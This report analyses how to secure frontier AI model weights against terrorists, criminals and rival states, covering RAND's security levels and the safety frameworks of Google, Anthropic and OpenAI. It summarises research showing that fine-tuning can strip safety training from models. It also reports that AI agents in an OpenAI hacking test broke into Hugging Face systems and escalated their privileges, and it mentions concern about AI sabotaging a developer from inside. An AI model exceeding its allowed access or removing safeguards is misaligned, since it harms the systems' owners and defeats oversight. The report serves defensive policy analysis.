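# Protecting AI Model Weights: Preventing Non-State Misuse and Denying Rival States a Lead

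## What are the two security goals, and how is protection of model weights measured?

Model weight security is the part of computer security that tries to stop people from copying an AI model's weights. The weights are the numbers a model acquires during training, many billions of them in a large language model, and together they encode its abilities. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and sell access to the outputs. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without going through the company.

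Developers and governments say they protect model weights mainly to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and criminals, and to stop rival states from catching up or pulling ahead by stealing a model. These two goals involve different adversaries and different definitions of failure, so the right amount of protection may also differ, though people often group both under the word "security".

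### What a thief gets

Developers pay most of the cost of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time) before anyone uses it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024), supplies most of the vocabulary in this field. It gives estimates of reported training costs: $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Developers also needed huge datasets and many refinements to the training process, and the weights are the product of all this spending.

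To use a stolen copy, a thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At half a cent, a hundred million tokens (about 75 million words) would cost $500. A small group on rented machines would probably pay more per word than a big company does, but even many times that amount would be far less than $78 million. Developers find the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, because many employees have to know it and an engineer can memorize it. A thief might also be able to work it out from the files.

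Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, added some understanding of machine learning as a third requirement in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Nevo considered all three requirements minor compared with producing the weights from scratch.

As Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up study, a stolen training method is useful only to a thief with the computing power, data and engineers to train a model with it. Stolen weights can be used straight away. They matter especially for the terrorism case because even a small group with no research programme could use them.

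Some safeguards are separate from the model, such as input and output filters and staff who watch for suspicious accounts, and these stay with the developer when the weights are stolen. Others are part of the model, which has been trained to refuse certain requests. A thief gets these with the weights but can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on a small set of new examples.

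Researchers have removed the safety training from AI models many times, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects several results. Lermen and colleagues did it to a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues needed about a hundred examples for a similar attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes can be enough, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026).

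The Llama experiments used an old open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The results probably still apply to a stolen frontier model, since a thief with the files is in the same position as someone who downloaded them. Developers are trying to build safeguards that survive tampering. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) describes a growing number of training methods meant to make removing safeguards nearly as hard as retraining the model, but no one has yet made them work robustly. Deleting the dangerous knowledge would be better than teaching the model to refuse, because fine-tuning away a refusal exposes only abilities the model still has. Even then, a capable model can regain the missing knowledge from documents in the prompt.

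*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that keeping weights secret solves only part of the problem, because researchers have also stripped safeguards from closed models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the fine-tuning services that developers sell. That is true, but the developer can monitor and close a customer's account, and has no such control over a thief. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly distinguishes tricking a model with clever prompts, which may produce unsafe behaviour for a while, from holding the weights, which lets a thief make an unrestricted version and distribute it widely.

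The developer also cannot get the files back. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

### What counts as failure

The goal of preventing non-state misuse fails if any one dangerous actor obtains the capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If a group that wants such a weapon gets an unrestricted copy of a model that really can help, the goal has failed, even if no other group has one. It has still failed if the developer has since built a better model because, as Nevo says in the interview, a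 model that can do something terrible can still do it a few months later.

Lead denial fails if a particular rival gains relative to the defender, so facts that are irrelevant to misuse become central. Stealing weights means copying them, which leaves the developer with the model, so the damage to the lead comes entirely from the rival's improvement.

Let W be the ability of the stolen model, R the ability of the best model the rival already has, and T the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous if misused.

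- Lead denial: the rival gains W − R if W is greater than R, and nothing otherwise.
- Misuse prevention: the goal fails if W is at least T and any dangerous actor holds a copy.

R appears only in the first condition and T only in the second. This model is crude because ability is not a single number and, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, a rival can also learn something about the developer's methods by studying the weights. But it still sorts the cases correctly. A criminal gang that steals a dangerous model and keeps it to itself defeats misuse prevention but does not change the lead between states. An intelligence service that steals the same model and uses it only in its own country's laboratories changes the lead but does not defeat misuse prevention. If that country already had an equally good model, it gains very little from the theft.

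Misuse prevention can also fail when a developer keeps its weights secret, because another developer may publish an equally capable model that dangerous actors can download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones, so this could happen with any given capability.

The goals also differ in how many adversaries a defender faces. Lead denial involves a few formidable rivals, while misuse prevention involves a large and mostly unknown crowd, and a single success by any of them is enough. Nevo shows how quickly small risks add up with an example of fifty employees who can read the weights, each with a 98% chance of not leaking them. If they act independently, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, so the chance of a leak is nearly two in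 three. The same calculation applies to fifty outside groups.

### RAND's five levels of attacker

The protection a goal needs depends on how strong the attacker is. RAND rates attackers on a scale of five "operational capacity" levels, OC1 to OC5, each with a rough staff, duration and budget. A matching scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, describes the defence. RAND repeated both definitions unchanged in its 2026 study.

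| Attack | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Examples | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional experience, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyists; wholly untargeted attacks | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers; strong groups on low-priority jobs | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professional efforts |
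| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; an insider has access but fewer resources | Famous criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely stops crime syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4: likely stops most standard operations of this kind |
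| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The few highest priorities of the most capable states | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

The levels classify operations rather than the organisations behind them. A strong hacker group that launches untargeted attacks is running an OC2 operation, even if it is capable of more. A leading state's routine operations are OC4, and the top states can run more than a hundred of these a year. Its operations are OC5 when the target is among its highest priorities. Whether a developer faces OC4 or OC5 therefore depends partly on how badly a government wants that particular model.

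The budgets cover only the specific operation, not whatever the attacker built beforehand. A state that already has a stock of tools and secret software flaws would pay far less for one more break-in than an outsider starting from nothing. Ten million dollars alone does not buy an OC4 operation, at least by RAND's definition, because an OC4 attacker also has legal cover and the ability to tap the phone network.

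OC3 is the level that matters most for misuse. It covers well-resourced terrorist organisations, crime syndicates and insiders, who can be as different as a senior researcher with a grudge and a ten-person hacking crew. RAND groups them together because defending against each takes a comparable investment. The measures needed for each only partly overlap, and the SL3 benchmark includes all of them.

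An older threat scale from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, ranks terrorists differently from RAND. It places very sophisticated terrorist groups in its top level alongside national militaries, one step above professional intelligence operatives. I don't think this contradicts RAND as much as it seems to.

MITRE's levels sort attackers by goal as well as skill. The top level is for attackers who want to cripple an organisation, and stealing valuable information belongs one level down. MITRE's table gives no staff numbers or budgets, so it is little help in judging whether a real terrorist group could run an operation bigger than OC3.

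RAND's scale ranks adversaries by their ability to steal a model, not by their ability to do harm with it. A group may have hacking skill without expertise in biology, for example, or the reverse. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) found no standard way to rank adversaries by the danger they would pose with a model across both cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

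### How firm are the levels?

RAND built the scales from expert judgement. It interviewed 32 people: 14 staff from frontier AI companies, six security experts from industry, six from national security agencies, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. With their help, RAND defined the five attacker levels and compiled 38 methods of attack, from password guessing to armed break-in. The experts estimated how feasible each method would be at each level, on a scale of 1 to 5, against an average technology company with only basic protection. RAND generally assigned each defensive measure to the lowest security level whose attackers had a realistic chance of using the method it blocks.

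Eight of the 38 methods were rated probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. They partly explain the jump from SL3 to SL4, where developers must start using measures such as specialised hardware and isolated storage.

The experts largely agreed about the bottom of the scale but disagreed sharply about the top. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The labels are therefore a more reliable guide to protection against hobbyists and ordinary criminals than against intelligence services, whose best work rarely becomes public.

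The definitions of the security levels are also imprecise. Systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, or most of them, while a system at SL5 only "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that "likely" has no probability attached. The missing probability matters because the experts' feasibility scores refer to a single operation, and RAND warns that many attempts raise the chance that one succeeds. A defence with a 90% chance of stopping each independent attempt will more likely than not have failed at least once by the seventh.

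### The common view

The scales describe what it would take to keep a model from a particular attacker, but they don't specify which level a given model needs. RAND leaves that decision to others and says it depends partly on what the model can do, whether those abilities threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether people can already get comparable abilities elsewhere.

On a common view, the adversary determines the security level a developer needs. Terrorists and criminals belong to OC3, so preventing misuse calls for about SL3. Rival states run OC4 operations routinely and OC5 operations when the target is valuable enough, so denying them a lead calls for SL4 or SL5. On this view, a developer concerned only with misuse can stop at a level that a company could reach with extensive but familiar corporate security measures, and only competition between states justifies going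 further.

The lookup is reasonable within limits, but it assumes that non-state groups and states are separate threats. SL3 may not stop a terrorist group that can hire people with the skills of a state. If a state steals the weights and then sells, shares or loses them, the group can get them without breaking into the developer, so preventing misuse would require keeping the state out too. For denying a rival state a lead, SL5 adds little if the rival lacks the computing power to exploit a stolen model or would have built an equal one within a few months anyway.

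## What protection do developers and laws now ask for under each goal?

The largest developers follow the common view in asking for more protection against states than against misuse, but the levels they ask for are mostly lower. For most kinds of misuse they ask for less than SL3 or name no level, and where they name the strongest states as the threat, they ask for at most SL4. Anthropic makes an exception for models that could help create new biological and chemical weapons, for which it recommends about SL4.

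Developers set these levels in safety frameworks, which are published policies that call for stronger protection when a model's abilities reach a set level, called a capability threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in effect from July 2026) both refer to RAND's security levels. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses its own scale of "High" and "Critical" thresholds and relies on general computer security standards instead of RAND's.

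| Capability threshold | Attacker in scope | Level asked for | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear help for people with low to medium resources | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | "2+" | A leak could do great damage, but those who gain most are unlikely to be able thieves |
| Google: strong help with cyberattacks | Same, though states may be interested | "2+" | Defenders can adapt; more security would cost too much innovation |
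| Google: large-scale manipulation | Same | "2+" | Harm comes slowly and society can defend itself |
| Google: AI research substantially accelerated | Threat actors in general | SL3 | A thief could move on to stronger models, but the weights are only part of what speeds up research |
| Google: AI research fully automated | Anyone with enough computing power | SL4 | A thief could soon reach far more dangerous abilities |
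| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft | People with basic technical training could cause a catastrophe |
| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | Well-resourced, well-staffed groups | Roughly SL4 (recommended to the industry) | The model could replace scarce experts |
| Anthropic: automated research | Everyone up to teams backed by top states | Roughly SL4 (recommended to the industry) | Fast progress could threaten international security and the balance of power |
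| OpenAI: High | External and internal adversaries, not ranked | A list of controls, no RAND level | More terrorism and cyberattacks; early signs of self-improvement |
| OpenAI: Critical | Not stated | None yet; development halts until OpenAI specifies a standard | New kinds of threat with no precedent |

### Google's cost-benefit reasoning

Google's level 2+ is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced outside groups. Google's examples include a team dedicated to insider risk, background checks for staff with sensitive access, round-the-clock incident response and mock attacks that imitate skilled hacking groups. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop largely the same attackers but requires more. Google reserves SL3 for a higher threshold, where it may add controls that prevent anyone from accessing the weights alone.

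Two companies that both cite "SL3" could have quite different defences, because a company can adopt the goal of a RAND level without the measures RAND lists under it. Google does this, and RAND offered the lists as information for security teams rather than as a compliance standard.

Google gives a separate reason for each threshold. For weapons, it accepts that a leak could be highly damaging because some chemical and biological threats are hard to defend against. It asks for no more than 2+ because the people who would benefit most from the model have few resources and are unlikely to pose a serious theft threat at the OC3 level. This argument assumes that the people who steal the model are the same people who use it.

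Google's reasoning about cyberattacks departs furthest from the common view. Google says that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists hacking, but it still recommends 2+. It expects automated defences and changes in behaviour to limit the damage after a theft, so it judges that the benefits of stronger security would not justify the harm to innovation. If Google had set the level by the adversary alone, it would have recommended SL4.

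Google treats manipulation the same way. A model that can systematically change people's beliefs in high-stakes settings would do its harm fairly slowly, giving society time to respond, and Google sees this as a reason against expensive security measures.

The recommended security levels rise only when a model speeds up AI research. A model reaches the first research threshold when its use has substantially accelerated AI progress from its historical rate. Google recommends SL3 at this threshold because a thief could use the model to build stronger ones, and the effects on society might last a long time. Google doesn't recommend a higher level because it expects the acceleration to come from many models built into a company's working methods, so a thief who took only the weights would have to rebuild the rest.

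That reason no longer applies at the second research threshold, where a model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same total cost. A thief with enough computing power could then quickly develop AI with much more dangerous abilities, perhaps before anyone could defend against them. Google recommends SL4 at this threshold and accepts that this may substantially harm innovation.

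Google recommends its security levels as appropriate minimums for the whole field, and says they will do little good unless everyone follows them. It also allows itself to accept less security in several cases. Google can judge its existing security adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models, or decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It may also lower a recommendation if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

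This last exception makes sense for preventing misuse, because a terrorist who can download an equally good model gains little from stealing one. It can also make sense for denying rival states a lead, since they can download the public model too. Matching the security of other developers is harder to justify. If all of them protect their models poorly, a thief can steal from any of them, and each company can cite the others as evidence that its own security is adequate.

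### Anthropic's plans and its recommendations

Anthropic lists its own plans in one column of a table and its recommendations for the industry in another. SL4 appears only among the recommendations. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever other companies do, but says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It therefore does not require SL4 for either threshold.

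For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's own plan nearly matches the industry recommendation. Both apply once a model significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such weapons with catastrophic potential. The recommendation is for developers to make a strong argument that individuals and relatively small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the product or by stealing the weights. Anthropic thinks the argument about theft will probably require precautions against opportunistic attackers, such as central control over software updates and third-party applications. It plans to keep or improve its existing protections and expects to meet the recommendation continuously.

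Anthropic doesn't give a RAND security level for that recommendation. RAND describes SL2 as likely to stop most opportunistic professional efforts, so the recommendation's wording seems closer to SL2 than to SL3, which is the common view. Google's level for a similar threshold, 2+, is also close to SL2.

The columns differ for novel weapons. The model must be able to stand in for scarce specialists, so that a well-resourced team could design and deploy a new weapon without recruiting one. Anthropic thinks there may be only hundreds of these specialists in the world. Its example of such a team is a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. The weapons it has in mind could have consequences that match or exceed those of COVID-19.

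The people who benefit from this model are much more capable than those in Google's argument about weapons, so Google's reassurance that the likely users would be bad at theft is much weaker here. A programme with millions of dollars could in principle spend more on a break-in than RAND assumes for OC3, though it would also have to pay for the weapon, and money alone would not make it an OC4 attacker.

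Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for such a model. The exact level would depend on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible set of shared safety rules. This threshold is based on misuse for mass-casualty weapons rather than on who leads in AI, yet the recommended security is at the level that the common view reserves for competition between states.

Anthropic's own plan for novel weapons is more modest and does not commit the company to SL4. The company will apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to such weapons, and share policy proposals with governments.

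The third threshold covers automated research in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Anthropic names energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself, but for now it tests only for AI research. It recommends that a developer be able to argue that no user or team, including one backed by a top state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe through theft or use of the model. The argument should also cover employees, up to the chief executive. The security level is again roughly SL4.

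Anthropic promises to research unusual ways of stopping the world's best-resourced attackers, which suggests that it doesn't think existing methods are good enough. It also plans to log all critical AI development work centrally and have AI check the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders.

Anthropic's recommendations could become binding on the company in some circumstances. If it has or will soon have a model that automates research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong safety argument along the lines of its recommendations. If it has strong evidence that all its closest competitors can make such arguments, it will do so too. Neither commitment applies in a close race against a careless competitor, though Anthropic says it might still pause.

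### How the strongest attackers came into scope

Anthropic's earlier policies made firmer commitments but aimed to stop a narrower range of attackers. In the first version, from 2023, the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of risk, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The protections were grouped into sets called AI Safety Levels (ASLs).

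The ASL-3 security standard in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was meant to stop most criminals, terrorist organisations and corporate spies. It was not meant to stop state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, or a few non-state groups with state-level backing. These excluded groups can build new attacks from zero-days, software flaws that the maker does not know about or has not fixed.

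In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the standard again by excluding sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state. Until then it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Its reason was that the biological threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards across the board, than through theft. Few employees would be capable of stealing a model, so Anthropic thought that they did not change the risk much. (A thief who posted the weights online would also reach large numbers of people.)

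Anthropic argued in 2025 that the danger at its automated research threshold generally did not depend on theft. Its concern was AI systems that sabotage the company from inside. Its 2026 recommendation for automated research explicitly covers theft by teams backed by top states.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 as Version 3.0. It now uses ASLs only to describe protections it already has. For future models, it describes the argument a developer should be able to make and the attackers that argument should cover. The policy now covers the strongest states, but only in its recommendations to the industry. Anthropic's stated reason is that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

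### OpenAI and the first Critical model

OpenAI asks for the same security controls at all three of its High thresholds. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches High in AI self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would.

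OpenAI's controls include encryption, strong authentication, strictly limited access, multi-person approval for changes to critical systems, and external audits. All are familiar from other industries. OpenAI says they protect against external and internal adversaries but does not say how strong an adversary they should stop. It therefore asks for the same protection whether the danger is a lone terrorist or the early acceleration of AI research.

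The 2025 framework is stricter about Critical models, requiring OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In biology, Critical covers models that can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or that can carry out the whole engineering process themselves. In cybersecurity, it covers models that can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or that can plan and run new kinds of attack from a general instruction.

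The rule soon applied to a real case. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, an unreleased model. The company said it was strengthening the encryption and protection of the weights, isolating test environments and restricting network access. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

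OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which AI agents running one of its hacking tests broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

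By September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It had restarted the large training run on August 28 and released the model on September 3. The company argued that it had reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists two routes to severe cyber harm, malicious people using the model and the model itself taking unauthorised actions, but does not list theft of the weights.

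OpenAI did take measures that should make theft harder. Its *Safety overview* (2026) mentions stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, the saved copies of a model made during training. Network controls that keep a misbehaving model from reaching the internet can also slow a thief trying to send out a very large file. None of these announcements identifies the attackers the new controls should stop, so an outsider cannot tell whether Astra's protection is nearer to SL3 or SL4.

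The case also shows that companies' requirements differ. Google's framework has only one cyber threshold, so a model as capable as Astra would still fall under 2+. OpenAI treats that level of ability as a reason to halt development until it has written a new standard.

### Automated research and the absence of SL5

All three companies reserve their strictest treatment of AI research for models that could automate it, but they measure automation differently:

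- Google asks whether a model can do all the work of any of its AI research teams at about the same cost.
- Anthropic asks whether its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also counts a doubling of the rate of AI progress, if AI is a plausible cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.
- OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

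Anthropic's doubling is a demanding test because improvements multiply. If more computing power and better methods together normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, two years' worth of progress is an 81-fold gain.

Tests based on the pace of progress can fail to trigger security when it is needed. Anthropic says that a model that greatly sped up research would not meet its test if other factors slowed progress by a similar amount. A rival that stole the model might not face the same slowdown. Anthropic's threshold is also met if the company finds that its models could replace its researchers, which is closer to what a thief would care about. Google sets alert thresholds slightly below its main ones so that it can prepare before a model crosses them.

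None of the three asks for SL5. Anthropic wants a developer to be able to argue that even teams backed by top states will not gain much from theft, but it suggests security roughly in line with SL4. RAND designed SL4 to protect against such states' standard operations rather than their highest priorities, and a model that could replace a leading company's researchers would be an obvious candidate for such a priority.

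The policies give some reasons for not requiring stronger security. Google worries that even SL4 could slow innovation, and both Google and Anthropic argue that one company's security achieves little if other companies' weights remain easy to steal. Feasibility, on which RAND's experts disagreed, probably matters too. Anthropic's promise to explore "unprecedented levels of security" implies that it cannot achieve them yet.

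Google and Anthropic both leave some room for security above the levels they name. Google calls its levels minimums and says its actual security may often exceed them. Anthropic says a developer should calibrate its defences to the strongest plausible attacker outside a shared safety regime. For automated research, that attacker could well be an OC5 operation, in which case Anthropic's principle would require more security than the level Anthropic suggests.

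The companies also say little about keeping a lead. Anthropic comes closest by mentioning the balance of power, but the argument it wants from developers is about catastrophic harm. Google worries that a thief from any country could quickly build much more powerful systems. Both arrive at SL4 for automated research because they think theft could lead to disaster, and neither says which country should be ahead.

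### Laws on securing weights

Most of these frameworks are voluntary, but GovAI counts them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. European and Californian law asks developers to explain how they protect their weights, but does not set a RAND security level for them to meet.

Developers of general-purpose models can follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs the Code must state which attackers its security is meant to stop. These must include outside attackers who are not states, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do now and are likely to do later. The Code does not name states, so the company makes the initial judgement about whether to expect them, though a company with a model that could automate AI research would have trouble explaining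 why it did not. The Code exempts models that are less capable than one whose weights are already public, on much the same logic as Google's exception.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties. The law covers every kind of thief without ranking them. Developers can face a civil penalty for not following their own framework, which gives them some reason to avoid precise promises.

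OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy both the Californian law and the European Code, counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The Preparedness Framework sets a far higher threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The security measures listed in the *Frontier Governance Framework* are encryption, continuous monitoring, multi-party approval, personnel screening and restrictions on outgoing network traffic, and they do not vary with how dangerous the model is.

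Companies can also separate their legal commitments from their more ambitious ones. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework may go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic addresses SB 53's specific definitions in separate compliance documents and recommends SL4 in its voluntary policy.

The United States briefly had a rule aimed more directly at lead denial. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which brought model weights under export controls for the first time. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with exceptions for companies from close allies. The rule did not cover open-weight models or closed models weaker than the best open-weight model.

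An export licence requirement offers limited protection against theft, because an intelligence service stealing weights would ignore it. The rule mainly restricted where developers could choose to send their weights, which can still reduce the risk of theft if weights are easier to steal in some places than in others. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it.

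## How much protection keeps weights from terrorists and criminals?

Google asks for no more than level 2+ against weapons misuse because it thinks the likely users would be bad at theft. A more general version of that reasoning supports the common view that SL3 is enough to prevent misuse:

1. The people who would gain most from a dangerous model have few resources of their own.
2. People with few resources are poor thieves.
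3. A developer that can stop OC3 attackers (criminal gangs, insiders and well-resourced terrorist groups) has therefore done enough.

This works fairly well for lone amateurs, but less well for criminal hackers or for a group that already has money and scientists. The conclusion also depends on how many people try to steal the weights and whether developers have actually built the defences.

### Who becomes dangerous with a stolen model?

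A state weapons laboratory already employs specialists, so a model that can answer technical questions helps it little. A novice with no one to ask gains much more, but may still not become dangerous.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the problem to a ladder and a gate. An actor's expertise, money, materials and equipment are rungs, and AI can add more. The gate is the height at which a particular harm becomes feasible for that actor. Suppose a weapon takes ten rungs. A novice who starts with two and gets five from the model still can't make it. A team of trained biologists that starts with eight and gets two can, even though it got less than half as much help from the model as the novice did.

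Experiments with novices are consistent with this so far. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, that ratio would mean about 34% with the model, which is a large gain. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, however, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed multi-stage work. Those models are now more than a year old, so current ones might do better.

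Experts have got further with AI. In 2026 researchers used it to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, made and tested nearly 300 of them, and obtained 16 working viruses. They needed specially trained models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening, none of which comes with a stolen language model. CSIS concludes that a malicious novice is unlikely to be able to make biological weapons soon, but that AI may strengthen a well-resourced laboratory or a skilled insider. The argument for moderate protection leaves out such laboratories and insiders.

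The argument has a different problem when applied to cyberattacks. A model that finds and exploits software flaws is very useful to people who already break into computers for a living, and they are also well placed to steal it, whereas weapons expertise and hacking skill may rarely occur in the same group.

### Are weak groups still poor thieves?

RAND based its attacker levels on what experts thought feasible in 2024 and warned that the feasibility of some methods might change substantially. AI has since taken over much of the work of an intrusion. Smith (2025) reported for *Fortune* that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's coding tool against roughly 30 organisations. Because the attackers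 had state backing, the case is better evidence that AI saves skilled attackers labour than that it gives amateurs the skills they lack.

Stronger models have appeared since then. In an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7, a US official said that Anthropic's Mythos model had found flaws in highly secure government systems within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models did exploit a previously unknown flaw, then gave themselves greater privileges and moved from system to system. CSIS also cites a May 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete alone has been doubling every few months.

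Anthropic could stop the 2025 attackers partly because they were using its service. Criminals can avoid being stopped this way by running an open-weight model themselves. In July 2026 the UK institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack, while the best American systems completed 28.5. A thief using Kimi K3 would still have had a lot to do, but less than without AI.

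Defenders have the same AI tools. Systems in a US government contest found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced patches for 11. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days after the break-in. So AI may not make a well-run developer easier to steal from overall. But it makes RAND's descriptions of attackers less reliable, because one person with good AI agents may now be able to do work that took several people in 2024.

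### How the number of attempts changes the risk

Even if each thief is poor, many thieves can add up to a serious risk. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds and n the number of attempts in a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one theft is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

An attempt here means a serious effort to reach the weights, rather than a single scam email. The numbers in this table are illustrative because nobody outside the companies knows the real ones.

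| Attempts a year | Chance that each one succeeds | Chance of at least one theft in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05% | about 1% |
| 400 | 0.05% | about 18% |
| 20 | 1% | about 18% |
| 400 | 1% | about 98% |

Twenty theft attempts with a 1% chance of success each are about as dangerous as 400 with a 0.05% chance each. A developer that faces 400 poor thieves a year must keep each one's chance of success to about 0.0025% to hold the yearly risk at 1%. This is a much harder standard than SL3, which requires only that a developer can "likely" stop a typical OC3 operation.

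AI can raise both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds, because automation makes attempts cheaper and more effective. If attempts double from 20 to 40 a year and each one's chance of success doubles from 0.05% to 0.1%, the yearly risk rises about fourfold, to 3.9%.

Several companies may also hold models with the same dangerous ability, and a terrorist needs only one of them. If four companies each have an independent 1% chance of losing their weights, the chance that at least one does is almost 4%.

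Real attempts are not fully independent. A developer that catches one thief can close the route before the next one tries it, which lowers the risk. An undiscovered weakness raises the risk, because it helps every thief who finds it. Suppose a developer faces 20 attempts a year and is 90% sure that each has a 0.05% chance of success, but there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 1%. The yearly risk of a theft is then about 2.7%, and two-thirds of it comes from the possibility that the defences are worse than the developer thinks. Testing the defences can therefore reduce the risk more than adding another untested measure.

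### What SL3 requires

RAND's SL3 benchmark includes everything in SL1 and SL2 and adds measures against attackers with unexpected access, such as an employee, someone with a zero-day, or someone who has studied the system for longer than the people who built it. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level.

Reducing the number of people who can reach the weights is a central measure, because each of them could steal the weights, take a bribe or lose a password to an outsider. Some of RAND's experts said the number must fall to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. SL3 also requires strict control over sensitive access, for example by making a second person approve it.

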